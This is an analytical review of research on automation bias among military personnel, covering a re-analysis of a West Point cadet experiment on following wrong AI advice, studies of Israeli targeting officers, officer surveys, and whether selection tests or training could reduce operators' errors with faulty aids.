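The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right. The AI was wrong in about half of all these easier rounds, so the error rates per wrong recommendation are about twice as high. The last row gives these rates, estimated from a regression on 870 wrong-advice rounds that adjusts for AI background, beliefs about AI, practice accuracy, age and sex.

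Cadets followed wrong advice 20 times, but would have done so about 46 times at the civilian rate. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. In the regression, a cadet's odds of following wrong advice were about 0.4 times a civilian's, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.8.

None of the personal characteristics in the regression predicted the error. This is weak evidence that they don't matter, because each person faced only about one wrong recommendation from the AI in the easier rounds, which is enough to compare two groups but hardly enough to distinguish one cadet's susceptibility from another's. For AI background, the interval ranges from about a 15% decrease to about a 35% increase in the odds of an error per standard deviation, assuming that the published coefficient is standardized. The model also fits a straight line, so it could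 miss a curved relationship like the one Horowitz and Kahn reported for civilians.

As Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, the design covers commission errors only.

### Resistance to AI, or reluctance to change an answer?

Cadets changed their answers about 55% as often as civilians, whether the advice came from an AI or a person. Cadets changed 6.5% of their answers after AI advice and 6.1% after human advice, while civilians changed 12.1% and 11.1%. This suggests that cadets are not especially good at handling AI, because they would then have differed from civilians more when the advice came from an AI.

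These rates are lower than those in the paper's descriptive tables (14% for cadets and 23% for civilians), and Kahn and colleagues don't explain the difference. But cadets switched much less than civilians in both sets of figures. The simplest reading is that cadets were more reluctant to change an answer, whether the advice came from a human or an AI. Kahn and colleagues report error rates only for AI advice, and the same rates for human advice would show whether any of the cadets' advantage was specific to machines.

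Cadets had good reason to keep their first answers. The advice was right about half the time, so a participant's chance of being right in a disagreement equaled their own accuracy. Based on the practice rounds, a cadet who always kept the first answer would be right in 77% of disagreements, and a civilian in only 52%. Many of the civilians probably could not identify the aircraft even in the "easier" rounds, in which case following wrong advice was not automation bias.

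The regression adjusts for practice accuracy, but five yes-or-no answers measure skill poorly. By a standard calculation, luck accounts for about three fifths of the variation in practice scores among cadets and three quarters among civilians. Adjusting for such a noisy score removes only part of the difference in skill, so the estimated effect of being at West Point may include the rest.

Practice accuracy did not predict the error in the regression, but skill has two opposing effects on this measure that could cancel out and hide a real influence. Skilled people have more opportunities to be led astray, because more of their first answers are right, but they are probably less likely to give up a right answer.

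Some civilians may also have paid little attention. Suppose a quarter of them clicked at random before and after the advice, and the rest behaved exactly like cadets. Random clicking would change half of those participants' answers, so the civilians' overall switching rate would be 23%, the published figure. Their overall error rate with wrong AI advice would be about 12%, compared with 8% for cadets. Inattention, rather than too much trust in the AI, could therefore explain a sizeable part of the gap, though probably not all of it.

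Cadets seemed to use advice more carefully than civilians in one respect. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested and in 4.6% when they described it as still undergoing testing. For the matched civilians, the description made almost no difference (11.7% and 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets match their confidence to a system's record, which West Point tries to teach. That habit is sensible when test results predict performance, but in this experiment the advice was equally accurate under both descriptions, so the cadets were responding only to a label. A crew with the same habit would be relying on the system having been tested in the conditions in which they fight.

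### Were the cadets really as averse to algorithms as civilians?

Rejecting correct advice from an automated system can also be fatal. The USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

Kahn and colleagues expected cadets to show less algorithm aversion than civilians but concluded that they did not. The reported aversion rates were 44.4% of rounds for cadets (229 of 516) and 45.1% for civilians (718 of 1,592). But these figures almost certainly include many rounds in which nobody rejected anything.

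The totals of 516 and 1,592 are close to the number of easier rounds in which each group should have received AI advice. For cadets, that number is 236 people times five rounds times 44%, or about 519. The AI was right in about half of those rounds, or about 258. If cadets had rejected correct advice 229 times, they would have rejected it 89% of the time. The figure for civilians would be 90%.

The likely explanation is that Kahn and colleagues define "following" the AI as switching to its answer. A participant whose first answer matched the AI's correct answer had nothing to switch to, so the round seems to have counted as a rejection of correct advice. They also say that they analyzed cases in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but the totals are far too large for that, because excluding the rounds in which the two answers matched would have removed about half of the rounds.

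Estimating the rates for disagreements alone requires assuming that the AI was right in exactly half the rounds and guessing how often people's first answers were right. Practice accuracy is one guide to first-answer accuracy, but it gives the odd result that civilians followed wrong advice more readily than right advice. Civilians may have improved after practice, so the table also shows a first-answer accuracy of 65%, at which they would have followed right and wrong advice equally often.

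| Assumed accuracy of first answers | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Cadets, 77% | 30 of 59 (51%) | 20 of 199 (10%) |
| Civilians, 52% | 304 of 382 (80%) | 143 of 414 (35%) |
| Civilians, 65% | 201 of 279 (72%) | 143 of 517 (28%) |

On these estimates, cadets rejected correct advice less often than civilians, as Kahn and colleagues had originally predicted. Cadets also distinguished correct advice from incorrect advice, which civilians did poorly or not at all. Cadets accepted about half of the correct recommendations they disagreed with and a tenth of the incorrect ones.

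The estimates for cadets are sensitive to how often the AI and the first answers were right. If the AI was right in 11 rounds more or fewer than half, which is ordinary chance variation, the cadets' rejection rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 68%. A different first-answer accuracy would change it further. Kahn and colleagues could resolve this uncertainty by recalculating both errors from the rounds in which the first answer and the advice differed.

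Kahn and colleagues also conclude from the same counts that both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice. This may well be true, since people in both groups usually kept their first answers. But the published comparison exaggerates the difference, and the reported test result does not match the counts. For the cadets, they report a McNemar's test statistic of 339, but counts of 229 and 20 give about 175.

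A corrected analysis would probably make the cadets look better on both errors, but it would not show why. Someone who can recognize the aircraft will naturally accept advice that corrects a slip and reject advice that contradicts what they can clearly see of the wings, even without any particular understanding of AI.

### Did West Point make the difference?

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presented the result as an effect of training. Kahn and colleagues are more careful about the cause in the body of their paper, although their abstract says the findings suggest that military education and exposure to AI can shape how AI influences war.

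The cadets had encountered more AI than the civilians. West Point teaches all cadets to work with AI tools, and its theme for the 2024–25 academic year was "The Human and the Machine". Thirty-three of the 236 cadets (14%) got both AI quiz questions right, compared with well under 1% of the original civilian sample.

But differences in AI background don't explain the result very well. Kahn and colleagues argue that the cadets had moved further along the civilian curve towards good calibration. However, the cadets' average AI background score of 0.41 is almost exactly where switching peaks on the fitted curve. By that curve, they should have switched slightly more than the civilians, who averaged 0.25, but they switched much less.

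The two scores are not quite comparable because Kahn and colleagues gave knowledge more weight in the new index and added degree subject. Recombining the cadets' average scores with the original weights gives about 0.39, which is still near the fitted peak. In the raw civilian data, however, switching was highest at a score of about 0.2, which would put the cadets past the peak. Even so, AI background did not predict errors in the West Point regression, and the gap between cadets and civilians remained after adjusting for it, so any protection the cadets got from exposure to AI came through something the index didn't measure.

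Selection is a strong alternative explanation. West Point chooses its cadets before training them, and its applicants have already chosen a military career. Fifty-nine per cent of the cadets were studying science, technology, engineering or mathematics, compared with 36% of the civilians. The 45% of cadets who volunteered for the study may also have been more conscientious than their classmates. University attendance only loosely matches the civilians to the cadets on these factors, because the civilian sample included anyone aged 25 or under who had attended any university in nine countries.

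The cadets and civilians also differed in nationality. Kahn and colleagues do not report a comparison of the cadets with American civilians alone, which would be a useful check, though an imprecise one. If the 702 civilians were spread evenly across countries, only about 78 were American. Together, they would have received about 87 wrong recommendations from the AI in the easier rounds and made perhaps 16 errors.

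The three years between the surveys are probably less of a problem. Between 2022 and 2025, people became familiar with chatbots that make confident mistakes, which might have made anyone more cautious about AI. That caution would explain a gap after AI advice, but not easily an equally large gap after advice from a human analyst.

All cadets also go through basic training and take courses that emphasize decisions with serious consequences. Such training might teach people to look carefully and stand by what they saw. These habits have nothing to do with AI, so they would fit the similar results for both kinds of adviser. The results would also fit a tendency among self-assured people to apply to West Point.

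Testing the same cadets on arrival and again before graduation would separate these explanations better. The researchers would also need to test students at similarly selective civilian universities at both times, because students everywhere get older and use more AI. The cadets in this experiment were all taking the same course and were about the same age, so they barely differed in military training.

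Even if training did help, the result may not apply to the wider military. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the study, told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The crews who use targeting aids include enlisted specialists and mid-career officers, and Kahn and colleagues recommend testing non-commissioned officers and officers later in their careers.

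### Evidence from serving personnel

Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The claim is defensible only in a narrow sense, because other researchers had already tested service members with automated aids. The experiment on trust propensity, for example, tested 17 Army aviators, but it did not measure how often they accepted the automation's mistakes.

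For *Black Box Warfare*, a much larger study that appeared in July 2026, Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, as quoted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, "contrary to widespread fears of automation bias".

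In one study, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, adds that giving participants more detailed information closed this gap. He says the team found no evidence of automation bias in this context, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

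The sample is far more relevant to targeting crews than a class of cadets would be, and a realistic interface is an improvement on a survey about wing shapes. But officers can prefer human sources and still rely too much on both humans and automated systems. Suppose that only half of all proposed strikes are justified, and that officers approve 80% of those proposed by human analysts and 70% of those proposed by a system. They trust the system less, but of every 100 strikes it proposes, they still approve at least 20 that are unjustified. Ruling out automation bias requires knowing which recommendations were wrong and whether participants could have discovered the errors.

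The finding on detailed information has the same problem. According to the abstract, features that explained the AI's recommendations reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluations. But higher approval is an improvement only if most of the additional approvals are for sound strikes. An explanation that made every recommendation more persuasive would also close the gap between AI and human sources.

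According to the abstract, trust in military AI varied with individual predispositions. According to a reader's comment under Schneier's post, which summarizes some of these from the paper's tables, men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes, and technological literacy was related to how certain people were of their decisions. But a vengeful officer might approve more strikes whoever recommended them, so approving more strikes does not necessarily mean relying more on AI. These traits would predict susceptibility only if they mattered more when the recommendation came from the system and was wrong.

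The experiments also had no civilian comparison group, so they can't show whether soldiers are more averse to AI than other people. They do show that members of an armed service that uses such systems don't automatically defer to them. This is consistent with research published by the Australian Army Research Centre, which monitored people's choices in realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force. The researchers warn against assuming that people will always take account of the data an AI system gives them.

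Operators could behave differently in war than in an experiment. Journalists reported that Israeli operators sometimes took as little as 20 seconds to approve suggestions from Lavender, a system that searched databases for suspected combatants in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later *Washington Post* article, think this early reporting was probably wrong that operators had only seconds to decide. They attribute how Lavender was used to the confidence level that commanders had agreed to accept. If they are right, operators who approved weak recommendations may have been following the rules of engagement. Individual susceptibility would then explain little, because even a sceptical operator has limited freedom to ignore a standard set by commanders.

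### What officers and cadets say about AI

Attitude surveys also contradict the view that soldiers trust machines uncritically. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them aged between 36 and 55. Each officer read nine descriptions of a military AI technology in a fictional war with a major power, and rated their trust on a five-point scale after each one. The descriptions varied at random in features such as the AI's purpose, precision, degree of autonomy and regulator, and the casualties that followed.

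They trusted AI more when it was highly precise, had a non-lethal purpose and left some control to humans. Fewer civilian casualties, more friendly lives saved, a larger contribution to the mission and international regulation also increased trust. The individual effects were modest. With trust rescaled from 0 to 1, maximum precision raised it by 0.11 compared with moderate precision, less than half a point on the original scale.

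Lushenko argues that these results contradict earlier claims that service members defer uncritically to machines. They do suggest that officers consider the right things, since an operator should rely more on a precise system than on an imprecise one. But officers taking the survey knew how precise each system was and what had happened when the Army used it. Operators often have to judge a recommendation without knowing either, and someone who would sensibly distrust an imprecise AI in a survey may still accept its answer when busy.

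How sceptical these officers were is also debatable. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) summarises service members as questioning the merits of teaming humans with machines. Yet average trust was 0.66 for AI used to protect forces and 0.68 for AI used to collect intelligence, both on the trusting side of the scale.

*Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (Lushenko and Sparrow, 2024) examined the common assumption that younger soldiers trust AI more readily. Kahn and colleagues interpret this research as showing that cadets are optimistic about what AI can do but discerning about its use.

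The cadets in their own survey fit that description. They were more likely than the matched civilians to find AI exciting, to see many benefits in it, and to call it dangerous. The difference most relevant to reliance was in whether they thought AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans. Among civilians, those who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets, those who disagreed outnumbered those who agreed by 7 points.

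This scepticism about accuracy is a plausible reason for cadets to keep their own answers, but they kept them just as firmly when a human analyst disagreed with them. In the regression, beliefs about AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. Cadets and civilians had nearly the same overall trust scores (0.61 and 0.59), although their behaviour differed a good deal.

### Does time in service help?

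Longer service could make an operator less likely to follow an automated aid's mistakes by making the rest of the job easier. A gunner who no longer has to think about the radio has more attention left to check the aid's recommendations.

*Military experience predicts military multitasking better than laboratory measures in officer cadets* (Hilla, Stefani and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for the first part of this argument. The researchers recruited 40 German officer cadets and analysed data from 36, who had served for 1 to 12 years (about 3 on average). The cadets did a multitasking exercise on a computer, took working memory tests and carried out a simulated military operation at a training facility. In an earlier version of that operation, cadets solved arithmetic problems and memorized radio signals while shooting at targets.

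Cadets who had served longer did better in the simulated operation. Their performance was only weakly related to their results on the computer task and the working-memory tests. In the group's earlier study, both the computer task and length of service had predicted performance, so length of service is the more consistent predictor. Hilla and colleagues suggest that military experience may affect performance so strongly that laboratory measures no longer predict it.

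A sample of 36 people is too small to support that conclusion. The researchers planned the sample to detect correlations of about 0.4, so they could easily have missed weaker links with working memory. Length of service averaged 3 years, with a maximum of 12, so a few long-serving cadets may have strongly influenced the result. People who struggle with military tasks may also leave early, which would make the remaining veterans look better even if they had learned nothing from experience.

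More importantly, the cadets had no aid whose advice they could accept or reject. The study is evidence that experienced operators are more skilled at a demanding military job. They might use their spare attention to check an aid or to take on more work, or they might check less because they have seen the aid succeed many times. In the 1990s, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found both omission and commission errors among professional airline pilots in flight simulators, so long practice in a dangerous job does not by itself prevent automation bias.

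## Could crews be selected for resistance to automation bias?

An armed service could probably reduce automation bias slightly by selecting for attention, but nobody appears to have shown that any selection test reduces it. Existing military tests predict grades in training, and some newer attention tests improve those predictions a little. If an attention test predicted who follows an automated aid's wrong advice about as well as it predicts performance on other military tasks, selecting the top half of applicants would lower the rate of following wrong advice by about 2 percentage points, and selecting the top fifth would lower it by about 3.

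### What armed services already test

The US Navy, Marine Corps and Coast Guard use the Aviation Selection Test Battery to choose pilots and flight officers (roughly, navigators). The U.S. Navy's *ASTB-E Overview* lists six parts. Four test mathematics, reading, mechanics, and knowledge of aviation and the sea, and a fifth is a personality questionnaire. In the sixth, applicants solve direction problems, do listening tasks and track a target with a stick and throttle, sometimes doing several at once. The Navy combines the results into scores from 1 to 9 to predict classroom and flying grades in early training.

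*Process-based measures in high-stakes testing* (Coyne, Jamison and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 6,000 people take the battery each year and that the Navy trains about 1,100 pilots. Selection mistakes are expensive because training a fighter pilot takes about five years and costs $3 million to $11 million, and 15% to 20% of naval aviators do not finish training.

The US Air Force has a similar battery. Both services also use spatial tests to choose operators of unmanned aircraft, according to Coyne, Draheim and colleagues (2024) in *Evaluation of New Measures of Spatial Ability and Attention Control*. Enlisted air traffic controllers qualify through the general test for American recruits, which mostly measures knowledge they have already acquired. It leaves many failures unpredicted. Only 41% of 3,447 Navy controller trainees between 2014 and 2022 passed without repeating part of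 the course, according to Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues in *Attention Control Measures Improve the Prediction of Performance in Navy Trainees*.

### What the newer tests predict

Researchers at the Naval Research Laboratory and Georgia Tech have been trying out short attention tests in which people perform a task instead of describing themselves. In the "flanker" test, a row of five arrows appears above two other rows. The applicant has to pick the lower row whose middle arrow points the same way as the outer arrows in the top row, and ignore the other arrows. Applicants answer as many as they can in 90 seconds and lose a point for each mistake. A "Stroop" version works the same way with the colours and meanings of words.

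The laboratory also designed a spatial test called the terrain task. Applicants see a map with north at the top and a rotated aerial view of the same ground, and work out which way the aircraft is heading.

In the 2024 study, 114 flight students took these tests before their introductory course. Classroom grades had a correlation of 0.38 with the flanker test and 0.39 with a combination of three attention tests, compared with 0.50 for the Navy's existing academic score. Adding the attention and terrain tests to the existing score explained another 4% of the variation in grades. No test significantly predicted which students would fail the course, but only 12 of 109 failed.

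The 2025 study tested 307 flight students, and its correlations were mostly lower. The last two rows of the table come from the official test battery the students had taken as applicants, and the others from laboratory tests.

| Test | Classroom grade | Introductory flying | Primary flying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft attitude (spatial) | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Terrain task (spatial) | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
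| Direction task (spatial) | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Flanker (attention) | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Stroop (attention) | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Official direction task | −0.03 | 0.02 | −0.03 |
| Official listening task (attention) | 0.09 | −0.07 | 0.03 |

The Navy's combined scores predicted performance better than most single tests, with correlations of 0.47 for classroom grades and 0.26 for primary flying. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation between students.

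Results also differ from job to job. Burgoyne and colleagues tested 490 Navy and Marine trainees. In their most successful attention test, "selective visual arrays", people see red and blue bars for a quarter of a second. They have to remember only the bars of one colour and then judge whether one of them has turned. Among about 66 controller trainees, scores on this test correlated at −0.40 with failing the course, so people with higher scores failed less often. But among 293 student pilots, none of the attention tests correlated significantly with any grade.

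Burgoyne and colleagues report that adding attention tests to the general recruit test raised the accuracy of predicting who would fail from 76.8% to 82.1%, or three more correct predictions among the 56 people analyzed. About three quarters of the controllers passed, so predicting that everyone would pass could have been nearly as accurate as using the recruit test alone.

The evidence closest to a targeting decision comes from *Examining cognition in action* (Zanesco, Denkova and colleagues, 2025), which tested 356 US soldiers in two rounds. The soldiers did a dull computer task in which they pressed a key for every digit except 3. In a separate session, they used a realistic replica rifle and had one second to shoot at projected images of armed attackers, but not at images of unarmed people. Soldiers who did better on the computer task were also better at holding fire, with correlations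 of 0.22 and 0.17 in the two rounds and 0.18 across both.

The drill had only five images of unarmed people, so each mistake changed a soldier's score by 20 points. A longer drill might have produced a higher correlation. A working-memory test was less consistent, correlating at 0.39 in the first round and 0.04 in the second with a drill that required soldiers to remember their targets.

Holding fire and resisting a wrong aid can both require interrupting a habit. An operator who has confirmed thirty correct labels in a row has to stop and reject the next one if it is wrong. But the soldiers in this drill had no aid, so their mistakes came from their own judgement or haste. An operator with excellent control over when they fire may still shoot a civilian whom software has labelled "hostile", because they trust the label.

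### Has anyone validated a test against a wrong aid?

No published military selection test battery appears to have been checked against how often people follow an aid's wrong recommendations. The closest work comes from the German Aerospace Center, which selects pilots and air traffic controllers. In 2009, Hasse, Bruder and colleagues set out in *Future Ability Requirements for Human Operators in Aviation* to distinguish people who monitor automation well from those who monitor it badly.

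One approach to selection uses eye movements. In Bruder, Weber and Hasse's *To look and (not) see*, people monitored an automated system that sometimes failed, and those who noticed a failure moved their eyes differently from those who missed it. Hasse and Bruder, in *Eye-Tracking measurements and their link to a normative model of monitoring behaviour*, tested a model of good monitoring on applicants for controller training. Grasshoff and Hasse, in *On the development of a monitoring test for selection of aviation operators*, worked on turning such a model into a selection test.

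This research is much more relevant to automation bias than a correlation with classroom grades, because participants used automation that could fail. But missing a malfunction is a different error from accepting a bad target label. Someone can watch a display closely enough to notice a malfunction and still accept a plausible but wrong recommendation from a system that seems to be working. The research also does not appear to have followed applicants into their jobs to see whether good monitors later made fewer such errors.

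The US Navy is developing a virtual-reality test that records eye movements, reaction times and behaviour, according to a 2025 Navy photo caption. The test is meant to assess spatial ability in future aviators. AVweb's *Navy Studies Pilot Screening With Virtual Reality* reports that it would complement the existing tests. The same equipment could presumably show whether an applicant inspects an image before accepting a label, but that would be a new use.

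A fairly simple study could properly validate the attention tests. A service could give them to recruits, select recruits without using the scores, and later have those selected identify vehicles with an aid that is sometimes wrong. The researchers would count how often each person followed wrong advice they could have checked and how often they rejected correct advice. A sample of about 194 people would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20.

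The recruits would also need to do the task without the aid, to show whether those who score well on an attention test make fewer errors because they are more skilled or because they are more resistant to the aid. A service may not care which it is, but if skill explains everything, a short test of vehicle identification would probably be a better way to choose people.

### How much would selection reduce errors?

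Without such a study, any estimate depends on assumed figures. Suppose operators follow 18% of wrong recommendations on average, which is about the adjusted rate for civilians in the West Point comparison. Suppose also that this rate varies between operators with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, and that an attention test predicts it with a validity coefficient of 0.20, similar to the result for soldiers holding fire.

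The average reduction in error rate is the validity coefficient times the number of standard deviations by which accepted applicants' average test score exceeds the mean, times the 12-point standard deviation of error rates. If test scores are normally distributed, the top half of applicants average 0.80 standard deviations above the mean. Their error rate should therefore be 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16 standard deviations lower, or about 2 points.

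| Applicants accepted | Average test score (standard deviations above the mean) | Shift in error rate (standard deviations) | Reduction (points) | New error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 90% | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 17.5% |
| Top 50% | 0.80 | 0.16 | 1.9 | 16.1% |
| Top 20% | 1.40 | 0.28 | 3.4 | 14.6% |

The top row matters because many services struggle to fill technical posts. Pilot training attracts several applicants for each place, but a unit that needs nearly every qualified image analyst it can find would gain almost nothing from selection.

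The calculation assumes that errors fall linearly as test scores rise and that everyone offered a place accepts it. It also assumes that the service ranks applicants on the attention test alone, which would be unwise. If the service gave equal weight to this test and an unrelated test of equal quality, it would keep about 70% of the benefit it would get from using either one alone. Taking the top fifth would then reduce errors by 2.4 points instead of 3.4.

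The 12-point standard deviation is a guess, and it has to describe real differences between operators. If every operator had the same 18% chance of following each wrong recommendation, an experiment with ten wrong recommendations per person would still produce scores with a standard deviation of about 12 points, by chance alone. A service that took its figure from such an experiment could be trying to select for a difference that doesn't exist.

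Unreliable measures can make the estimate too high or too low. If a validation study gave each person ten wrong recommendations and found a correlation of 0.20, chance variation across so few trials would have lowered that figure. The correlation with people's underlying error rates would be about 0.28. Selecting the top half would then reduce errors by about 2.7 points, and selecting the top fifth would reduce them by about 4.7.

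An unreliable selection test has the opposite effect, because the service has to choose people by scores that partly reflect luck. Burgoyne and colleagues' test of sustained attention had a reliability of only 0.64 among student pilots, many of whom scored close to the maximum. If the underlying ability correlated at 0.20 with following wrong advice, scores on a test like this would correlate at 0.16, and the reductions would be 1.5 and 2.7 points.

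Preselection also lowers correlations among trainees, because people who have already passed one set of tests differ less from one another. When Burgoyne and colleagues corrected for this, the correlation between visual arrays scores and controllers' setbacks strengthened from −0.30 to −0.47. But their correction used the spread of recruit-test scores among all young Americans, so the stronger correlation applies to choosing controllers from that whole population. Coyne and colleagues made no such correction because they wanted to predict results only among people who were already flight students.

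That approach seems right for a service that would add an attention test at the end of its existing selection process. If the earlier tests have already reduced the spread of attention scores by a fifth, the benefit of adding the new test will be about a fifth smaller than the table shows.

### Why a small reduction might still be worthwhile

Attention tests would add little time or expense to selection. The three in the 2024 study take less than nine minutes in total, and the services already give applicants several hours of other computer tests. By comparison, the Navy has spent about $250,000 on a student by the time primary flight training begins.

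Small improvements in prediction can also be worthwhile when a service selects large numbers of people. Burgoyne and colleagues cite an estimate by Held, Carretta and Rumsey that raising a validity coefficient by 0.02 would prevent 15 training failures among every 1,000 Navy controllers, saving $1.5 million. If fewer training failures alone justified using attention tests, any reduction in automation bias would come at no extra cost.

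The same reasoning applies to targeting. If an aid made 1,000 wrong recommendations over a campaign, operators at the average rate would follow 180 of them, and a crew chosen from the top fifth would follow about 146. The 34 avoided errors could include strikes on civilians or friendly forces. But about 146 errors would remain, and a commander who believed selection had solved the problem might remove other checks that prevent more errors than selection does.

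### Would the same people suit the next aid?

A trait that helps with one aid may not help with another. In the Army's gunner experiment, high perceived attentional control seemed to help gunners with a miss-prone aid and hurt them with a false-alarm-prone one. If that reversal is real, a service that selected crews for high scores and then bought a false-alarm-prone aid would make its crews perform worse.

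That experiment had only 24 participants and used a questionnaire, so it is weak evidence that a performance test would show the same result. A service could guard against the problem by validating its test with both kinds of aid and adopting it only if high scorers made fewer errors with each. This would require a larger validation study but would not lengthen the test for applicants.

Aids also change during an operator's career. Training a fighter pilot takes about five years, while a software update can change an aid's alert threshold in a day. People selected for their performance with one aid will probably work with several others before they leave the service.

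A test like the flanker, which involves matching arrows, doesn't depend on particular software, so it is less likely to become outdated than a simulation of today's targeting display. Its validity coefficient is probably lower, though, because tests that closely resemble a job tend to predict it better. A service could instead reserve the simulation for assigning trained operators to posts, such as approving strikes, and update it whenever the aid changes. It would then be choosing among fewer people, which limits the gain.

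### Faking and practice

Questionnaires are a poor basis for selecting crews for this resistance because applicants can easily guess the desired answers. Few applicants to a targeting crew would agree that monitoring automation is a waste of time, or admit that they cannot concentrate in a noisy room. A question about video games would be just as easy to answer falsely.

The Navy's personality questionnaire makes faking harder by having applicants choose which of two statements fits them better. In one sample pair, they choose between performing slightly worse when things get difficult and sometimes being late for appointments. Neither is flattering, so the better answer is less obvious. A service could write similar pairs about trust in machines, but it would first need good evidence that trust propensity predicts who follows wrong advice, and so far that evidence is weak.

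Applicants can't fake a good score on a performance test, but they can practise for it. In the official direction task, for example, applicants see an aircraft's heading and a camera view of four parking lots around a building, and must pick out the one in a given direction, such as south. The test has only 48 items, every applicant gets all of them, and they can use simple arithmetic instead of spatial ability. If the heading is 120 degrees and south is 180, the difference is 60 degrees, so the answer is the lot at two o'clock.

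Students in the 2025 study had averaged 43 out of 48 on this task as applicants. These official scores correlated at only 0.03 with their scores on the same task in the laboratory, usually more than a year later. Only the laboratory scores predicted grades. Coyne and colleagues suspect that applicants had practised and learned shortcuts, some using scrap paper, which they had forgotten by the time of the study.

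Practice is a plausible explanation, though nobody recorded who had practised. Scores bunched near the maximum would also weaken the correlations. So would the selection process, because people admitted with poor direction scores must have done well on other parts of the battery. But these two effects alone would be unlikely to reduce the correlation between two sittings of the same test almost to zero.

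Applicants can soon practice for a new test. The Navy added the terrain task to its battery in September 2023, and within three weeks an unofficial app offered a practice version. The terrain task should stay valid longer than the direction task, because the Navy can keep producing new maps and nobody has found an arithmetic shortcut for it. The flanker test is more vulnerable to practice, since an app could reproduce it exactly. For all of these tests, the validity coefficient is probably higher among people who have never seen the task than it would be after a service had used the test for a few years.

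If applicants knew that a test used a deliberately faulty aid, they could distrust all its advice for twenty minutes and then behave quite differently in a job where the aid was usually right. Blanket suspicion would lower their scores if the test penalized them for rejecting correct advice and gave them too little time to check every case. But the test still would not show how carefully they check after six months of routine work.

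### Who would the cut-offs exclude?

Any cut-off excludes a larger share of a group with a lower average score. Men on average do better on mental-rotation tests and have played more action games, so selecting on either would probably reduce the number of women in crews. A rule that favoured frequent gamers would be especially hard to defend, because it would reject people for how they spent their free time without testing whether they could do the job.

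Existing tests qualify some groups at lower rates than others. Burgoyne and colleagues report that 52% of men in the enlisted Navy qualify for air traffic control, compared with 31% of women, and 58% of white sailors, compared with 25% of African American sailors.

They also measured the gaps between their male and female aviation trainees. The table shows what those gaps would mean for a cut-off, assuming scores for both sexes are normally distributed with the same spread.

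| Test | Men's advantage (standard deviations) | Women who pass if 50% of men do | Women who pass if 20% of men do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy's pilot score | 0.67 | 25% | 7% |
| Antisaccade (attention) | 0.42 | 34% | 10% |
| Visual arrays (attention) | 0.12 | 45% | 17% |
| Sustained attention | 0.08 | 47% | 18% |

In the antisaccade test, people must look away from a flashing symbol to identify a letter on the other side of the screen. The estimates come from only about 40 to 50 women, all of whom had passed the Navy's selection, so the gaps among applicants could be noticeably different.

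A gap in scores between men and women would be easier to justify if the test predicted serious errors equally well for both. No test has met that standard for automation bias. Women in this sample had lower flying grades than men but the same classroom grades, and neither result shows how often they would follow an aid that was wrong. A service would have a weak case for a cut-off that excluded most otherwise qualified women for an expected benefit of 2 or 3 points.

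The choice of test could avoid much of this problem, although a test that is fair to one group may not be fair to another. Sustained attention scores barely differed between men and women but differed widely between white and non-white trainees (by 0.75 standard deviations). The visual arrays test had small gaps on both comparisons and, of the attention tests, best predicted failure among controllers. It would be sensible to check first whether this test predicts how people respond to a faulty aid, even though it did not predict student pilots' grades.

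## Could training, or fitting the aid to the operator, reduce automation bias?

Practising with an aid that sometimes fails can reduce automation bias, but it seems to help only with the kind of failure people have practised with. In one experiment, such practice reduced from 80% to 18% the share of people who missed the first fault the aid failed to announce, but it did not stop them from following a wrong diagnosis. Warnings help less than practice, and holding people accountable for their accuracy has worked better with students than with pilots. None of these experiments shows that training helps the operators most at risk. Fitting the aid to the operator can improve performance, but the main experiments on this did not test whether people followed the aid's mistakes.

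### Telling operators that the aid can fail

The easiest remedy is a warning, which an instructor can give in a minute. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) warned all 24 of their engineering students and told them to cross-check the aid.

The students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, the aid normally raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check for themselves by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and a graph of recent readings. Each reading disappeared after 10 seconds, and they had two other small tasks, so checking took continual effort.

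Half the students received only the warning. The other half also practised with an aid that failed to announce two of ten faults, and the experimenter told them how many faults they had caught. Everyone then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled the first nine correctly, failed to announce the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last. The table excludes one student who did not follow the instructions.

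| | Warning only | Warning and practice with missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first unannounced fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second unannounced fault | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The warning did not protect most students from an omission error. It may still have helped a little, but the experiment could not test this because it had no group without a warning.

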